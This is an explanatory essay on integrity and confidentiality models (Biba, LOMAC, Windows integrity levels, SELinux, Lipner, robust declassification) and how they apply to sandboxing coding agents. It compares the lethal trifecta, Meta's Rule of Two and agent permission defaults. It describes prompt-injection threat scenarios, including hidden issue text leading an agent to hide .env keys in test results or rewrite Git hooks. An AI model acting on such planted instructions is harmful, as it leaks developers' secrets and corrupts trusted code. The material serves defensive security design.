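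Some of the checking can move out of the model. A small conventional program could read the issue and pass on only the version number and the error code, both in a fixed format. Those two fields would then meet Biba's condition. However, the agent would not receive the customer's description of what happened, which is the part it needs for many bugs.

The ring policy requires that reading never corrupt the agent. A language model can make such corruption rarer but can't rule it out. A company that uses the policy anyway should treat everything at the agent's own level as possibly corrupted, and should keep anything that must not be altered at a higher level.

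### Biba's own choice

Biba recommended strict integrity because it gave the most protection he thought practicable and was simple enough to understand and verify. He expected some sites to find it too cumbersome and suggested the ring policy for them, but warned that protection against Trojan horses would then depend on programming conventions or users' own checks.

Biba liked the low-water mark less than strict integrity, although it prevents the same flows, because in practice it "has rather disagreeable behavior". Each read can shrink the set of objects a subject may change. A program that reads a low-integrity file halfway through a job can lose the write access it needs to finish, and then has to be restarted. Under strict integrity, the system refuses the read, and the program can carry on without the file.

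In another version, objects also drop in level when they are changed. An untrusted subject may write to a trusted file, but the file then becomes untrusted. Biba rejected this for general use because careless programs would lower everything to the least trusted level. This is label creep again, but towards distrust instead of secrecy. He also noted that such a system only makes bad changes visible and doesn't prevent them.

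Tracking corruption can still be useful when nothing blocks it. Biba described an audit policy that allows every access but keeps a running "corruption level" for each file, equal to the least trusted data that could have influenced it. He thought administrators in a fairly friendly environment might find it useful, but pointed out that they would learn of the damage only after it had happened. That may be early enough for source code that nobody has run or released yet, but probably not for a Git hook, which Git may run within minutes.

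### LOMAC: the low-water mark on Linux

About 25 years later, Timothy Fraser of NAI Labs tried to make the disagreeable policy acceptable to users. By then, researchers had built several Unix systems with mandatory labels, but few people outside research used them. In *LOMAC*, Fraser (2001) argued that this was because the systems broke existing software, needed a lot of administration or disrupted the way people worked. LOMAC was a module that an administrator could load into an ordinary Linux system without configuring it, and he hoped users would notice little difference.

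LOMAC has two levels. The trusted level contains the system's own programs, libraries and configuration files, and the untrusted level contains users' files, downloads and every program that communicates over the network. A file's level never changes, but a trusted process that reads an untrusted file becomes permanently untrusted, as do any processes it starts afterwards.

LOMAC treats network connections as untrusted files. A web server therefore loses its trusted status when it receives its first message, which is also the earliest an attacker could take it over. Fraser states that LOMAC cannot distinguish a compromised program from a sound one that has read the same data, so it treats them alike. The same reasoning suits a coding agent, because nobody can tell by inspecting the model whether the last issue it read has compromised it.

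LOMAC's restrictions don't depend on who the user is. On an ordinary Linux system, the administrator's account, root, can change anything. Under LOMAC, if an attacker gains root through a web server, the process they control is still untrusted and can't alter the system's programs.

The module sits between programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system. When a program asks to open or write a file, LOMAC compares the levels, passes the request on if it is legal, and then updates its records. In early versions, LOMAC checked the file name and the kernel then read it again from the program's memory, so a program could substitute another name between the two readings. Fraser fixed this by copying the name once and using the copy for both the check and the kernel's operation.

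LOMAC finds a file's level by looking up its location in a list of 25 rules. One rule, for example, makes everything under the users' home folders untrusted by default. If several rules match, the most specific one applies. The levels mostly follow the division Unix already makes between root's files and everyone else's, so LOMAC rarely refuses users something that Unix would have allowed.

Some necessary programs have to move untrusted data into trusted files, which the policy exists to prevent. The system logger takes messages from untrusted processes and writes them to a trusted log. A program called pump receives network settings from a remote server and writes them into the configuration files. LOMAC exempts both from losing their level, much as Bell-LaPadula exempts its trusted subjects. It also exempts the remote login program, because otherwise administrators could not maintain the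 machine from a distance. Another exempt program is a copying tool that lets an administrator promote a downloaded file after inspecting it. LOMAC would not stop an attacker who took over one of these programs while it was trusted.

LOMAC slowed ordinary work only slightly. Building the Linux kernel took 278 seconds with LOMAC and 270 without, an increase of 3.1%. A web server showed no measurable difference. The largest slowdowns were in tests of single operations, such as launching programs, which was 16.4% slower. Fraser had not yet tried to optimise the module.

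Fraser's evidence on LOMAC's usability is an anecdote, and there was no formal study. The chief scientist at NAI Labs ran LOMAC on his own workstation until a serious bug forced him to turn it off. Fraser fixed the bug, reinstalled the module one evening and forgot to tell anybody. The chief scientist used the machine lightly for 11 days without noticing, until Fraser happened to mention it.

LOMAC also had gaps. A program could bypass it by mapping a file into memory and changing the file there, because those changes required no further request to the kernel. LOMAC treated all temporary files as untrusted, so programs that depend on them, including the standard compiler, could not run as trusted. It also did not protect untrusted programs from one another, so a web server under an attacker's control could delete users' files.

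That last gap would matter most for a coding agent. Users' files, including a programmer's source code and Git hooks, are in the untrusted part. LOMAC would let an injected agent rewrite all of them while protecting the system's own programs from it. Fraser had tried a three-level configuration that also protected some users' files. It forced people to run separate text editors for files at different levels and remember which to use, and he dropped it. LOMAC went unnoticed for 11 days partly because it didn't interfere with users' own work.

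The policy later became available on BSD, another family of Unix systems. DragonFly BSD's manual page *mac lomac.4* describes auxiliary labels, which let a program start at a less trusted level and keep the ability to rise again. This partly answers Biba's complaint that a lowered subject cannot recover. It would be dangerous for an agent that still has the issue in its prompt, because the text that made the agent untrusted would still be there after it rose.

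### Windows: no writing up

Microsoft brought integrity levels to far more people with Windows Vista. Every process and file has a level, and the four main levels are Low, Medium, High and System. An ordinary user's programs run at Medium, administrative tasks at High and system services at System. Internet Explorer's Protected Mode ran the browser at Low, so that code from a malicious web page would not have the user's full powers.

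Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* describes three restrictions on what a less trusted process can do to an object. "No write up" stops the process from changing the object, "no read up" stops it from reading the object, and "no execute up" stops it from running the object. Windows applies "no write up" to every object by default. The other two are optional, and Windows uses "no read up" mainly to protect the memory of running programs.

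The names of the Windows options are easy to confuse with Biba's rules. Strict integrity forbids reading down, meaning that a trusted subject may not read untrusted data, and Windows has no such rule. Its "no read up" option is a confidentiality rule, since it stops a less trusted program from reading more trusted programs' data, and Windows leaves it off for ordinary files. As a result, a process may read anything that the ordinary permissions allow and may change only what is at or below its own level, which is close to the ring policy.

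According to Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?*, the mechanism's main purpose was to stop tampering, and preventing disclosure was secondary. Windows programs constantly share information, for example through copy and paste, and Microsoft feared that rigid barriers between one user's programs would break too many of them. Leaving files readable also makes it harder for malware to hide from the tools that look for it.

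Microsoft had also considered Biba's other policies. It objected to the low-water mark because of files that a process already has open. Suppose a trusted process has opened twenty important files and then reads an untrusted one. If Windows lowers the process's integrity level and leaves the files open, an untrusted process can now write to them. Other untrusted processes that previously had no access to this process may also be able to take it over and use its open files. If Windows closes the files, the program will probably fail.

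On strict integrity, Microsoft acknowledged that attackers often take over programs by feeding them malformed data. The Windows design assumes that a program handling untrusted data either runs at a less trusted level or verifies the data before using it, but Windows doesn't enforce this. Biba's ring policy has the same condition and also makes the program responsible for meeting it.

Windows kept one small part of the low-water mark. A new process takes the lower of its program file's integrity level and that of the process that started it. In Microsoft's example, a calculator whose file has the Low level runs at Low even when the user starts it from a window running at Medium. Windows thus lets untrusted code lower a process's level at launch, when there are no open files to worry about.

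Windows also restricts relabeling, the weak point that McLean's System Z exposed in Bell-LaPadula. A process with permission to change a file's label can set it no higher than the process's own level unless it has a special privilege, which Windows gives to nobody by default.

The result protects files much better from change than from disclosure. Malicious code in a browser running at Low can't overwrite the user's documents or install itself among the system's programs. But it can read most of those documents and send them out over the browser's network connection. A user can turn on "no read up" for particular folders, but few people know the option exists. Microsoft warned that the mechanism was not intended as a sandbox for applications.

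### Integrity levels and coding agents on Windows

Two makers of coding agents considered using Windows integrity levels for their sandboxes and reached opposite decisions. Such a sandbox would run the agent's commands at Low integrity, mark the project folder as Low too, and rely on Windows to block changes everywhere else.

OpenAI decided against using integrity levels for Codex. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, found the idea elegant on paper. But marking the folder as Low would leave the developer's real code among the least protected files on the machine, because every process at Low could write to it, including a browser that an attacker has taken over.

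Codex instead creates an identity that only its sandbox uses. In the first working version, Windows allowed a change to a file only if both the user and the sandbox's identity had permission to make it. The setup gave that identity permission to write in the project folder but explicitly denied it the .git folder, which normally contains hooks. The sandbox could read files almost everywhere. In Biba's terms, this is the ring policy with three levels, built from named permissions instead of an ordering.

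Biba required a folder to be at least as trusted as anything inside it, because somebody who can rename a folder can make a trusted name lead to a different file. A protected .git folder inside a writable project folder breaks this rule. The sandbox therefore has to stop the agent from writing inside .git and from moving it and putting a new one in its place.

Gemini CLI's Windows sandbox uses integrity levels. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* says that the sandbox marks the files and folders it needs to write to as Low, and that the marks remain after the session ends. It lists this as a side effect and gives a command for undoing it.

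The leftover marks correctly record that an agent of limited trust could have written those files. If the agent compiled a program, Windows will start it at Low the next time anyone runs it. This protection probably doesn't extend to a script, such as a typical Git hook, because Windows starts the script's interpreter, which has its own level. A developer's editor can open the marked files normally, because Windows doesn't restrict reading down. The marks also bring the risk that led Wiesen to reject the method.

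### Type enforcement: permissions without an order

Biba's policies and the Windows mechanism both rank everything from less to more trusted. *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies*, by Boebert and Kain, proposed type enforcement, which needs no such ranking. Type enforcement became the basis of SELinux, a National Security Agency (NSA) extension of Linux that now runs on Android phones and many other machines.

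The NSA's *SELinux Security Policy Abstractions* describes the scheme, in which each process has a label called a domain, each object has a label called a type, and configuration files state which domains may use which types and how. An example rule in Gentoo Wiki's *SELinux/Type enforcement* allows processes labelled `user_t` to execute files labelled `bin_t`. The labels are not ranked. Red Hat's *SELinux Policy Overview* adds that SELinux forbids whatever the rules don't allow and logs the refusal.

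An SELinux policy for the bug fix could give the agent its own domain and allow it to read issues and to read and write source files, with no access to hooks or .env. SELinux requires separate permission to read and to write each type, and it denies both by default. Windows, by contrast, restricts changes everywhere and leaves reading to the ordinary permissions.

Type enforcement can also express arrangements that a ranking can't. A designer can set up a pipeline in which each program receives data only from the one before it and passes data only to the one after. For the bug fix, one program might read issues, a second might check what the first extracts, and the agent might read only what the second approves. In a ranking, an agent allowed to read the second program's output may well be able to read other things at the same level. In the pipeline, the rules limit the agent to that one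 source, so nothing reaches it unchecked. The rules can't ensure that the check is good, and checking free text is difficult for the same reason that it is difficult for a model to check its own reading.

The rules also don't depend on what a process has done so far. If the agent's domain may read issues and write source files, the agent may do both in any order, and it keeps all its permissions after reading a suspicious issue. LOMAC changes what a program may do based on what it has read, whereas SELinux requires somebody to decide beforehand everything the program may do.

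Those decisions take a lot of work. For each new type, administrators must settle what every existing domain may do with it, and the number of combinations grows quickly. They sometimes run a system for a while, record what its programs normally do and then forbid everything else. Rules made this way may allow access that no program should have had in the first place. The method suits a server that does the same few things every day, but a coding agent may need a different compiler, test program or folder for each job, so rules based on last week's work would probably block some of this week's.

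## Combining the two: why one label is not enough and where the policies meet

A company that wants to prevent both leaks and corruption could enforce Bell-LaPadula and Biba's strict integrity at the same time. But if it uses a single scale of importance for both, with secret, trusted things at the top and public, untrusted things at the bottom, each model forbids the reads and writes between levels that the other allows. In the table, ℓ(s) is the subject's level and ℓ(o) is the object's level.

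| Access | Bell-LaPadula | Strict integrity | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | ℓ(s) ≥ ℓ(o) | ℓ(o) ≥ ℓ(s) | ℓ(s) = ℓ(o) |
| Write | ℓ(o) ≥ ℓ(s) | ℓ(s) ≥ ℓ(o) | ℓ(s) = ℓ(o) |

A subject can therefore read and write only at its own level. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) calls this a trivial policy, because information never moves from one level to another. If the customer's issue is at the bottom of the scale and the source code is at the top, no agent could read the issue to find out what is wrong and also read or edit the code.

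The contradiction disappears if the scale runs from trusted and public at the bottom to untrusted and secret at the top, because both models then let information flow upwards. But this scale has no place for the source code, which is trusted and secret, or for the issue, which is untrusted and public. A published install script would fit at the bottom and a garbled log of customers' names at the top, but most of what the agent handles in the bug fix would fit at neither end.

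### Two labels and four cells

The solution is to give every subject and object two independent labels, one for confidentiality and one for integrity. Bell-LaPadula governs the confidentiality label and Biba governs the integrity label, and an access is allowed only if both models permit it. Sandhu calls this the composite model and reports that several operating systems, databases and network products built for the military used it.

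With two values for each label, there are four cells:

```
            (untrusted, secret)
             /               \
 (trusted, secret)     (untrusted, public)
             \               /
             (trusted, public)
```

Data may flow up along the lines, but not down or between the two cells in the middle. Data at the bottom, such as the published install script, may go anywhere, and data at the top may go only to other places at the top.

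Sandhu points out that the composite model uses an ordinary lattice. Biba put the most trusted things at the top of his ordering, but the choice of top and bottom is arbitrary, and reversing his ordering makes information flow in the same direction in both models. The two orderings then combine into a product lattice, and a system that can enforce Bell-LaPadula on any lattice can enforce the composite model on this one without any new mechanism.

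The join works on each label separately. It is secret if either input is secret, and untrusted if either input is untrusted. Writing ⊔ for the join, the agent's context label changes like this during the bug fix:

- at the start: (trusted, public)
- after reading the issue: (trusted, public) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, public)
- after reading the source code: (untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret)

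Any job that combines a stranger's report with private code puts the agent in the top cell, which is both confidential and untrusted, even though neither input is both.

In Sandhu's version, subjects have fixed labels, and he tabulates what a subject in each cell may do to an object in each cell. Only two of the sixteen pairings allow no access at all, those between (trusted, secret) and (untrusted, public) in either direction. A programmer's agent and a stranger's bug report form such a pairing. A context label that rises as the agent reads avoids this deadlock, because the agent may read both kinds of data and is restricted only later, when it tries to write.

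### Sets of readers

The label "secret" can't distinguish a file that the whole company may read from one that only two people may read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which presents Microsoft's FIDES system, describes a finer label, the set of people who may read the data. The join of two such labels is the intersection of the sets, because only people who may read both inputs may read what an agent derives from them.

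Suppose that Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev may read the source code, that only Ana and Ben may read the .env file, and that only Ben and Chloe may read a report on last month's outage. Everybody may read the public issue. As the agent reads, its set of permitted readers shrinks:

- the issue: everybody
- the issue and the source code: {Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev}
- the same and .env: {Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev} ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben}
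- the same and the outage report: {Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Chloe} = {Ben}

Before the agent posts a message, the system checks that everyone who will see it is in the reader set. If Ana, Ben and Chloe share a private channel, the agent may post there after reading the source code but not after reading .env, because Chloe may not see the keys. If the agent then read a file restricted to Ana, the set would be empty and the agent could not post to anyone. This is label creep again, and it happens faster with reader sets than with two values, although each refusal is also better justified.

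### Lipner's model for commercial software

In *Non-Discretionary Controls for Commercial Applications*, Lipner (1982) tried to fit the two models to an ordinary data-processing business. He observed that military systems with lattice rules had enjoyed "reasonable success", meaning that people accepted them and could do useful work.

Young's lecture *Lipner's Model* lists five things such a business wants. Users should run existing programs and not write their own. Programmers should develop and test on a separate system. Moving a program into production should take a special process, and somebody should control and audit that process. Managers and auditors should be able to see the system's state and logs. Coding agents raise much the same concerns, with the agent in the programmer's role.

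Lipner first used Bell-LaPadula alone, separating production from development with categories. This was too inflexible, according to the University of Illinois course slides *Integrity Policies* (2009). For example, developers could not run a program to repair a damaged production database, because they had no access to production data. Lipner then added Biba's levels and simplified the categories. The table shows part of the result. It leaves out the confidentiality level, which is the same in every row, and uses "user" for the least trusted integrity level.

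| Subject or object | Confidentiality category | Integrity level and category |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Production | User, production |
| Application developers | Development | User, development |
| Production data | Production | User, production |
| Production code | Production | Operational, production |
| Code under development | Development | User, development |
| Software tools, such as compilers | None | Operational, development |

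Ordinary users have the same labels as production data, so they can read and change it. They can run production code but not change it, because the code is more trusted than they are and Biba's rule forbids changing anything more trusted than oneself. They can't run a compiler, because strict integrity requires whatever they read to carry their own integrity category, and the tools carry only "development". This meets the first requirement. Developers can run the tools and change code under development, but the confidentiality categories prevent them from accessing production data.

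However, a finished program can't move into production under the label rules alone. Its category has to change from development to production, and its integrity has to rise from user to operational. Young notes that neither model has an obvious way to do this. Lipner gave a small group of system controllers a special right, called downgrading. Sandhu describes these controllers as writing down, in contradiction to the *-property.

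The word "downgrade" covers two operations here. Declassification gives production users access to something they could not read before, and endorsement gives untrusted code a trusted label. A company does both when it merges an agent's patch and ships the program to customers.

Lipner's scheme uses only nine of its 3 × 2² × 2 × 2³ = 192 possible labels, so the size of the lattice is less of an obstacle than it sounds. The exceptions are a bigger problem. Young calls the result acceptable "but not entirely intuitive" and suggests that a different kind of model might be better. Karger, Austel and Toll (2000) later proposed another model in *A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity*, intended to meet commercial needs better than those built on Bell-LaPadula and Biba.

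### Robust declassification

A system can check confidentiality labels and integrity labels independently only if it allows no exceptions to the rules, and useful systems nearly always allow some. Under the strict confidentiality rule, known as noninterference, secret data may not affect public data at all. Even a login page breaks this rule, because the message "wrong password" reveals a little about the password.

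Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, use a one-line program to show what can go wrong. Here x and y are public and z is secret:

`if x then y := declassify(z)`

The programmer meant to release z in some circumstances. An attacker who can change x decides whether the release happens. Even without changing x, an attacker who can copy another secret into z decides what the program releases. If the attacker can do neither, the program releases only what the programmer intended.

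A software project could easily contain such a line. For example, a script might publish the private test log whenever an issue contains the words "needs log". Any stranger could then publish the log by typing those words in an issue, and a cleverer one might also submit an input that makes the tests print a key into the log.

Robust declassification requires that an active attacker, who can change untrusted data and watch, learns no more than a passive attacker, who can only watch. Myers and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work by Zdancewic and Myers. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) gives the assignment p := u × s as an example of a violation, where p is public, u is untrusted and s is secret. The attacker controls whether s leaks, because setting u to 0 reveals nothing about s and setting it to 1 reveals s exactly.

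If untrusted data cannot influence a release, designers can study what the system releases when nobody is attacking it and decide whether that is acceptable. They no longer have to imagine every attack, which is impossible when a stranger could write anything in an issue.

Everything in a coding agent's prompt can influence both whether the model sends something and what it sends. The agent may therefore release secret data only while its context is labeled trusted, so the confidentiality decision depends on the integrity label.

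Myers and colleagues don't claim that robustness is enough to make a release proper. An agent that has read only trusted material may still publish a key by mistake. The robustness rule would not apply to the agents that shared internal screenshots through public workarounds, unless untrusted text had influenced them. Some other rule has to determine which secrets may be released.

### The counterpart for endorsement

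Robust declassification is too strict for the login page, because the visitor's guess is untrusted but has to influence the answer. Myers and colleagues therefore add an operation that endorses untrusted data, and accept a weaker guarantee, qualified robustness, which lets untrusted data have a limited influence on what the program releases.

Endorsement has its own trap. In a sealed-bid auction that Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) describe in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, Alice and Bob send secret bids to an auctioneer they both trust:

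1. Alice submits her bid, and the auctioneer endorses it, so that she can't change it alone. The auctioneer broadcasts it under a label that forbids either bidder to reveal it without the other's agreement.
2. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but he can compute with it. He submits "Alice's bid plus one".
3. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid.
4. The auctioneer declassifies both bids, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin.

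The last step satisfies the rules for robust declassification, because both bids are trusted by then. The mistake came in step 3, when the auctioneer endorsed a value that depended on a secret Bob could not see. The login page can fail in the same way. Malicious code that isn't allowed to read the stored password can still submit it as the guess, and the attacker gets in without knowing the password.

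Cecchetti and colleagues propose transparent endorsement, a rule that lets a system endorse data only if whoever supplied it could have read it. A visitor's own guess at a password passes because the visitor typed it, but Bob's bid fails because he could not have read it. Transparent endorsement uses confidentiality to limit what a system trusts, just as robust declassification uses integrity to limit which secrets it releases. Cecchetti and colleagues call the combination nonmalleable information flow, after encryption schemes that prevent an attacker from turning one valid message into a related one.

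Combining the two policies is very restrictive in the four-cell lattice. Declassification may move data from (trusted, secret) to (trusted, public), and endorsement may move it from (untrusted, public) to (trusted, public). The bug fix ends up in (untrusted, secret), which nothing can leave.

An example shows why someone might want such a strict rule. An issue asks for a new test, and hidden text in the issue leads the agent to encode the keys from .env and store them among the test's expected results. A reviewer sees a plausible test and approves it. The patch is now trusted, so robust declassification allows the company to publish its tests later, including the encoded keys. Transparent endorsement would have blocked the approval, because the stranger who influenced the patch could not have read the keys.

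The rule would also block the approval of every legitimate patch that an agent wrote after reading a public issue and private code. Companies merge such patches all the time, and the risk of a leak is small if the patch never leaves the company. A company that wanted to obey the rule could endorse the issue instead of the patch. A developer would read the issue before the agent read any private code, remove anything hidden and mark the issue as trusted. The stranger who wrote the issue can already read it, so the endorsement is transparent, and the agent then works in (trusted, secret). However, the developer would have to notice any bad advice in the issue before seeing the code it would produce.

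The formal definition is also less settled than the intuition. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* argues that the formalism has not generalised well in later work on programming languages and nonmalleable information flow. The auction example is reason enough to be careful about endorsing anything derived from secrets, whichever definition is adopted.

### Four contexts and four actions

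The product lattice can now settle what the agent may do at each stage of the bug fix. Each sink needs a label of its own, and the agent may act if its context label can flow to the sink's label:

- The working copy of the source code is (untrusted, secret). Somebody will review it before it joins the trusted code.
- The Git hook is (trusted, secret), because Git runs it without any review.
- A public site is (untrusted, public), since anyone may see what the agent sends there.
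- The private team channel is (untrusted, secret). Its members may all read the code and the keys, and they don't treat the agent's messages as verified.

With a strict confidentiality rule, which allows no declassification, the results are:

| Context label | Edit a source file | Edit a Git hook | Contact a public site | Post to the team channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (trusted, public) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
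| (trusted, secret) | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| (untrusted, public) | Allowed | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| (untrusted, secret) | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Allowed |

The hook column depends only on trust and the public-site column only on secrecy, so two separate programs could enforce them without communicating.

Robust declassification changes one cell by allowing an agent in (trusted, secret) to contact a public site if the release is deliberate. An agent in (untrusted, secret) still may not, so the public-site column now depends on both labels. The program that guards against leaks must therefore check whether the agent has read anything untrusted.

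Robust declassification does not allow a series of web lookups that use secret data. Suppose a developer asks the agent to look up an error message from the private code. If the agent has read nothing from outside, it can send the query. But the page that comes back is untrusted, which moves the agent to (untrusted, secret), so it can't send a second query. To allow more lookups, the company would have to endorse particular documentation sites or keep copies of their pages on its own machines. Robust declassification doesn't help with the bug fix itself, because the agent reads the customer's issue first.

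The source-file column is permissive because the company labels the working copy untrusted. With a trusted label, it would match the hook column. The drawback is the same as under the low-water mark, in that a developer who runs the agent's version of the tests brings untrusted code into the session, which here has access to keys and a network connection.

Whether the agent may post to the team channel depends on who is in it. With the reader sets from the earlier example, if Chloe were in the channel, the result would change from "Allowed" to "Refused" as soon as the agent opened .env.

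### The lethal trifecta

Most developers don't track labels, and two simpler rules have become popular. One, set out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), is to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out.

In the table, this rule blocks only one cell, contacting a public site from (untrusted, secret). It allows the same action from (trusted, secret), so it agrees with robust declassification and is more permissive than the strict rule. The trifecta in effect applies robust declassification through the choice of tools instead of labels on data.

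Willison's rule is coarser than the context label, though, because it depends on what an agent can do rather than on what it has read so far. An agent that could read public issues but hasn't opened one is still labelled trusted, yet it already has the full trifecta. But a user can apply the rule in a minute, before the agent starts. Willison observes that vendors usually fix these leaks by blocking the route by which data leaves, but can't do much for users who combine tools from different sources. A single tool that reads email may supply both the private data and the attacker's instructions.

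Because the trifecta covers only leaks, it has nothing to say about damage to hooks.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) tries to cover that kind of damage as well. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of the three properties in a session. An agent that needs all three must either start a new session with an empty context or run under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused.

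Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it added state changes to the dangers he had named. He also reported a study from the same month in which researchers tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Models have since improved a good deal, but Willison's argument for limits outside the model doesn't depend on the exact success rate.

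On further thought, Willison objected to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of A and C as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. The table's hook column supports his objection, because the edit is refused even for (untrusted, public), which contains no secrets.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B may change only things that don't matter to its user's security, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

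The next table compares the rules where they differ most. Its last two columns show how much turns on the meaning of B.

| Context and action | Labels with robust declassification | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two, if B means only private data | Rule of Two after Ayzenberg's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (untrusted, public), edit a hook | Refused | No objection | Allowed | Needs supervision |
| (untrusted, secret), edit a hook | Refused | No objection | Needs supervision | Needs supervision |
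| (untrusted, secret), edit the working copy | Allowed | No objection | Needs supervision | Needs supervision |
| (untrusted, secret), contact a public site | Refused | Warns against it | Needs supervision | Needs supervision |

Ayzenberg's reading closes the gap that Willison found, since a hook on a developer's machine surely counts as sensitive. But it uses "sensitive" to mean secret when describing data and trusted when describing a system. This is the single scale of importance described at the start of this section. C likewise covers both sending and altering. The rule only counts properties, so it doesn't deadlock as the combined models do, but it doesn't show which kind of harm a given agent might do.

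In the third row, the agent reads the issue and the private code, then edits a working copy with no network connection. If C includes every change of state, the agent has all three properties, and the rule requires supervision for the whole session even though the labels wouldn't block any of its actions. A developer could argue that a later review of the patch is the supervision, or that edits to a disposable copy don't count toward C. Meta's examples allow such readings. Its travel assistant processes web pages and private data but doesn't have C, because it needs confirmation for each action and is limited in which addresses it may visit.

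Meta's example of a coding agent inside a company gives up A instead. The agent may change production systems, but a filter admits only data from known authors, and a person reviews material it wrongly blocks. This amounts to a strict integrity policy in which a person can make exceptions. A customer's issue would reach the agent only after somebody approved it.

Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration during a session. It may begin with A and C, browsing the web without access to anything sensitive, and then make a one-way switch to internal systems with its communication disabled. Its label then changes from (untrusted, public) to (untrusted, secret), and disabling communication is the right way to protect the secrets it is about to read. But this does not protect the hooks, because the text from the web is still in the prompt. Unless the switch also removes the agent's power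 to change trusted files, an instruction planted in that text can lead the agent to act on the internal systems.

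## The default permissions of current coding agents

The makers of coding agents choose the default permissions and change them often, so the table gives a month for each description. The descriptions come from Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's permission modes, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex, and GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* and *Configuring local sandbox settings* for Copilot.

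| Agent | Read files | Change files | Run shell commands | Use the network | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Allowed, after one question about reading outside the project | Allowed in the project, except protected paths | A second model reviews most commands that aren't read-only | A second model reviews requests and normally allows plain web requests | Anthropic, November 2026 |
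| Codex on the user's machine | Allowed | Allowed in the workspace, except protected paths | Allowed inside a sandbox | Off, unless the user approves | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| Copilot's command-line agent | Allowed | Needs approval | Read-only commands allowed; others need approval | Needs approval | GitHub, August 2026 |
| The same agent with its optional sandbox on | Project files and developer tools' settings | Working folder and .git | Run inside the sandbox | Sandbox allows outbound connections | GitHub, November 2026 |

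Protected paths are files and folders inside the project that the agent cannot change as freely as the rest. In Codex, they are .git and two folders of agent settings. Claude Code's list is much longer and includes editor settings, shell startup scripts, and configuration files for several package managers.

Unlike the others in the table, Copilot's sandbox restricts reading but leaves the internet open. According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, sandboxed commands can't read most of the user's home folder. Turning on the sandbox in the VS Code editor also leaves outbound connections open, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. The sandbox in Kilo, another coding agent, is of the more common kind. Kilo's *Sandboxing* says that it leaves reading unrestricted, limits writing to permitted places and blocks the network, but users have to turn it on.

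Agents that run on their makers' servers usually have stricter network limits. Codex works offline there after installing the project's dependencies, and a firewall limits which sites GitHub's cloud agent can reach.

### From approvals to a sandbox

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code launched with reads allowed but needed the user's approval to change files, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers who could read a command and judge its risk. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the approval requests, and they approved about 93% of them.

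Anthropic then added a sandbox to Claude Code. Inside it, commands can read files and write in the workspace but have no network access by default. The agent no longer needs approval for actions within those limits, and approval requests fell by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code. A second model now reviews most of the actions that users used to approve, and the sandbox can run alongside auto mode. Users can still choose Manual mode, which is stricter about some reads. Anthropic's *How we approach security* says that in Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools read anything outside the folder where it started. Read-only shell commands can still read more widely unless the user sets up sandbox rules to prevent this.

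### What people approve

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users were approving 97% of permission requests by August 2026. Most of these requests were probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they review a plan for the whole job more carefully than a single command.

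A controlled experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one approval request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than they would be at work, because the environment was built for the study and they had no project of their own at stake, but that doesn't explain why they refused less often as the session went on.

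*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be chance. It was 70% among respondents who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. The respondents weren't a representative sample and reported their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

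Respondents to the survey were most careful about requests to read secrets, which 21% often approved without close review. They were least careful about requests for access to the internet and connected tools, which 36% often approved that way. The usual defaults depend on people reviewing network requests more carefully than file reads, because the agent seldom has to ask before reading a file and a network request may be the last chance to stop a leak.

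Even a user who reads each request carefully can approve a harmful action, because the request may not show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, may look routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

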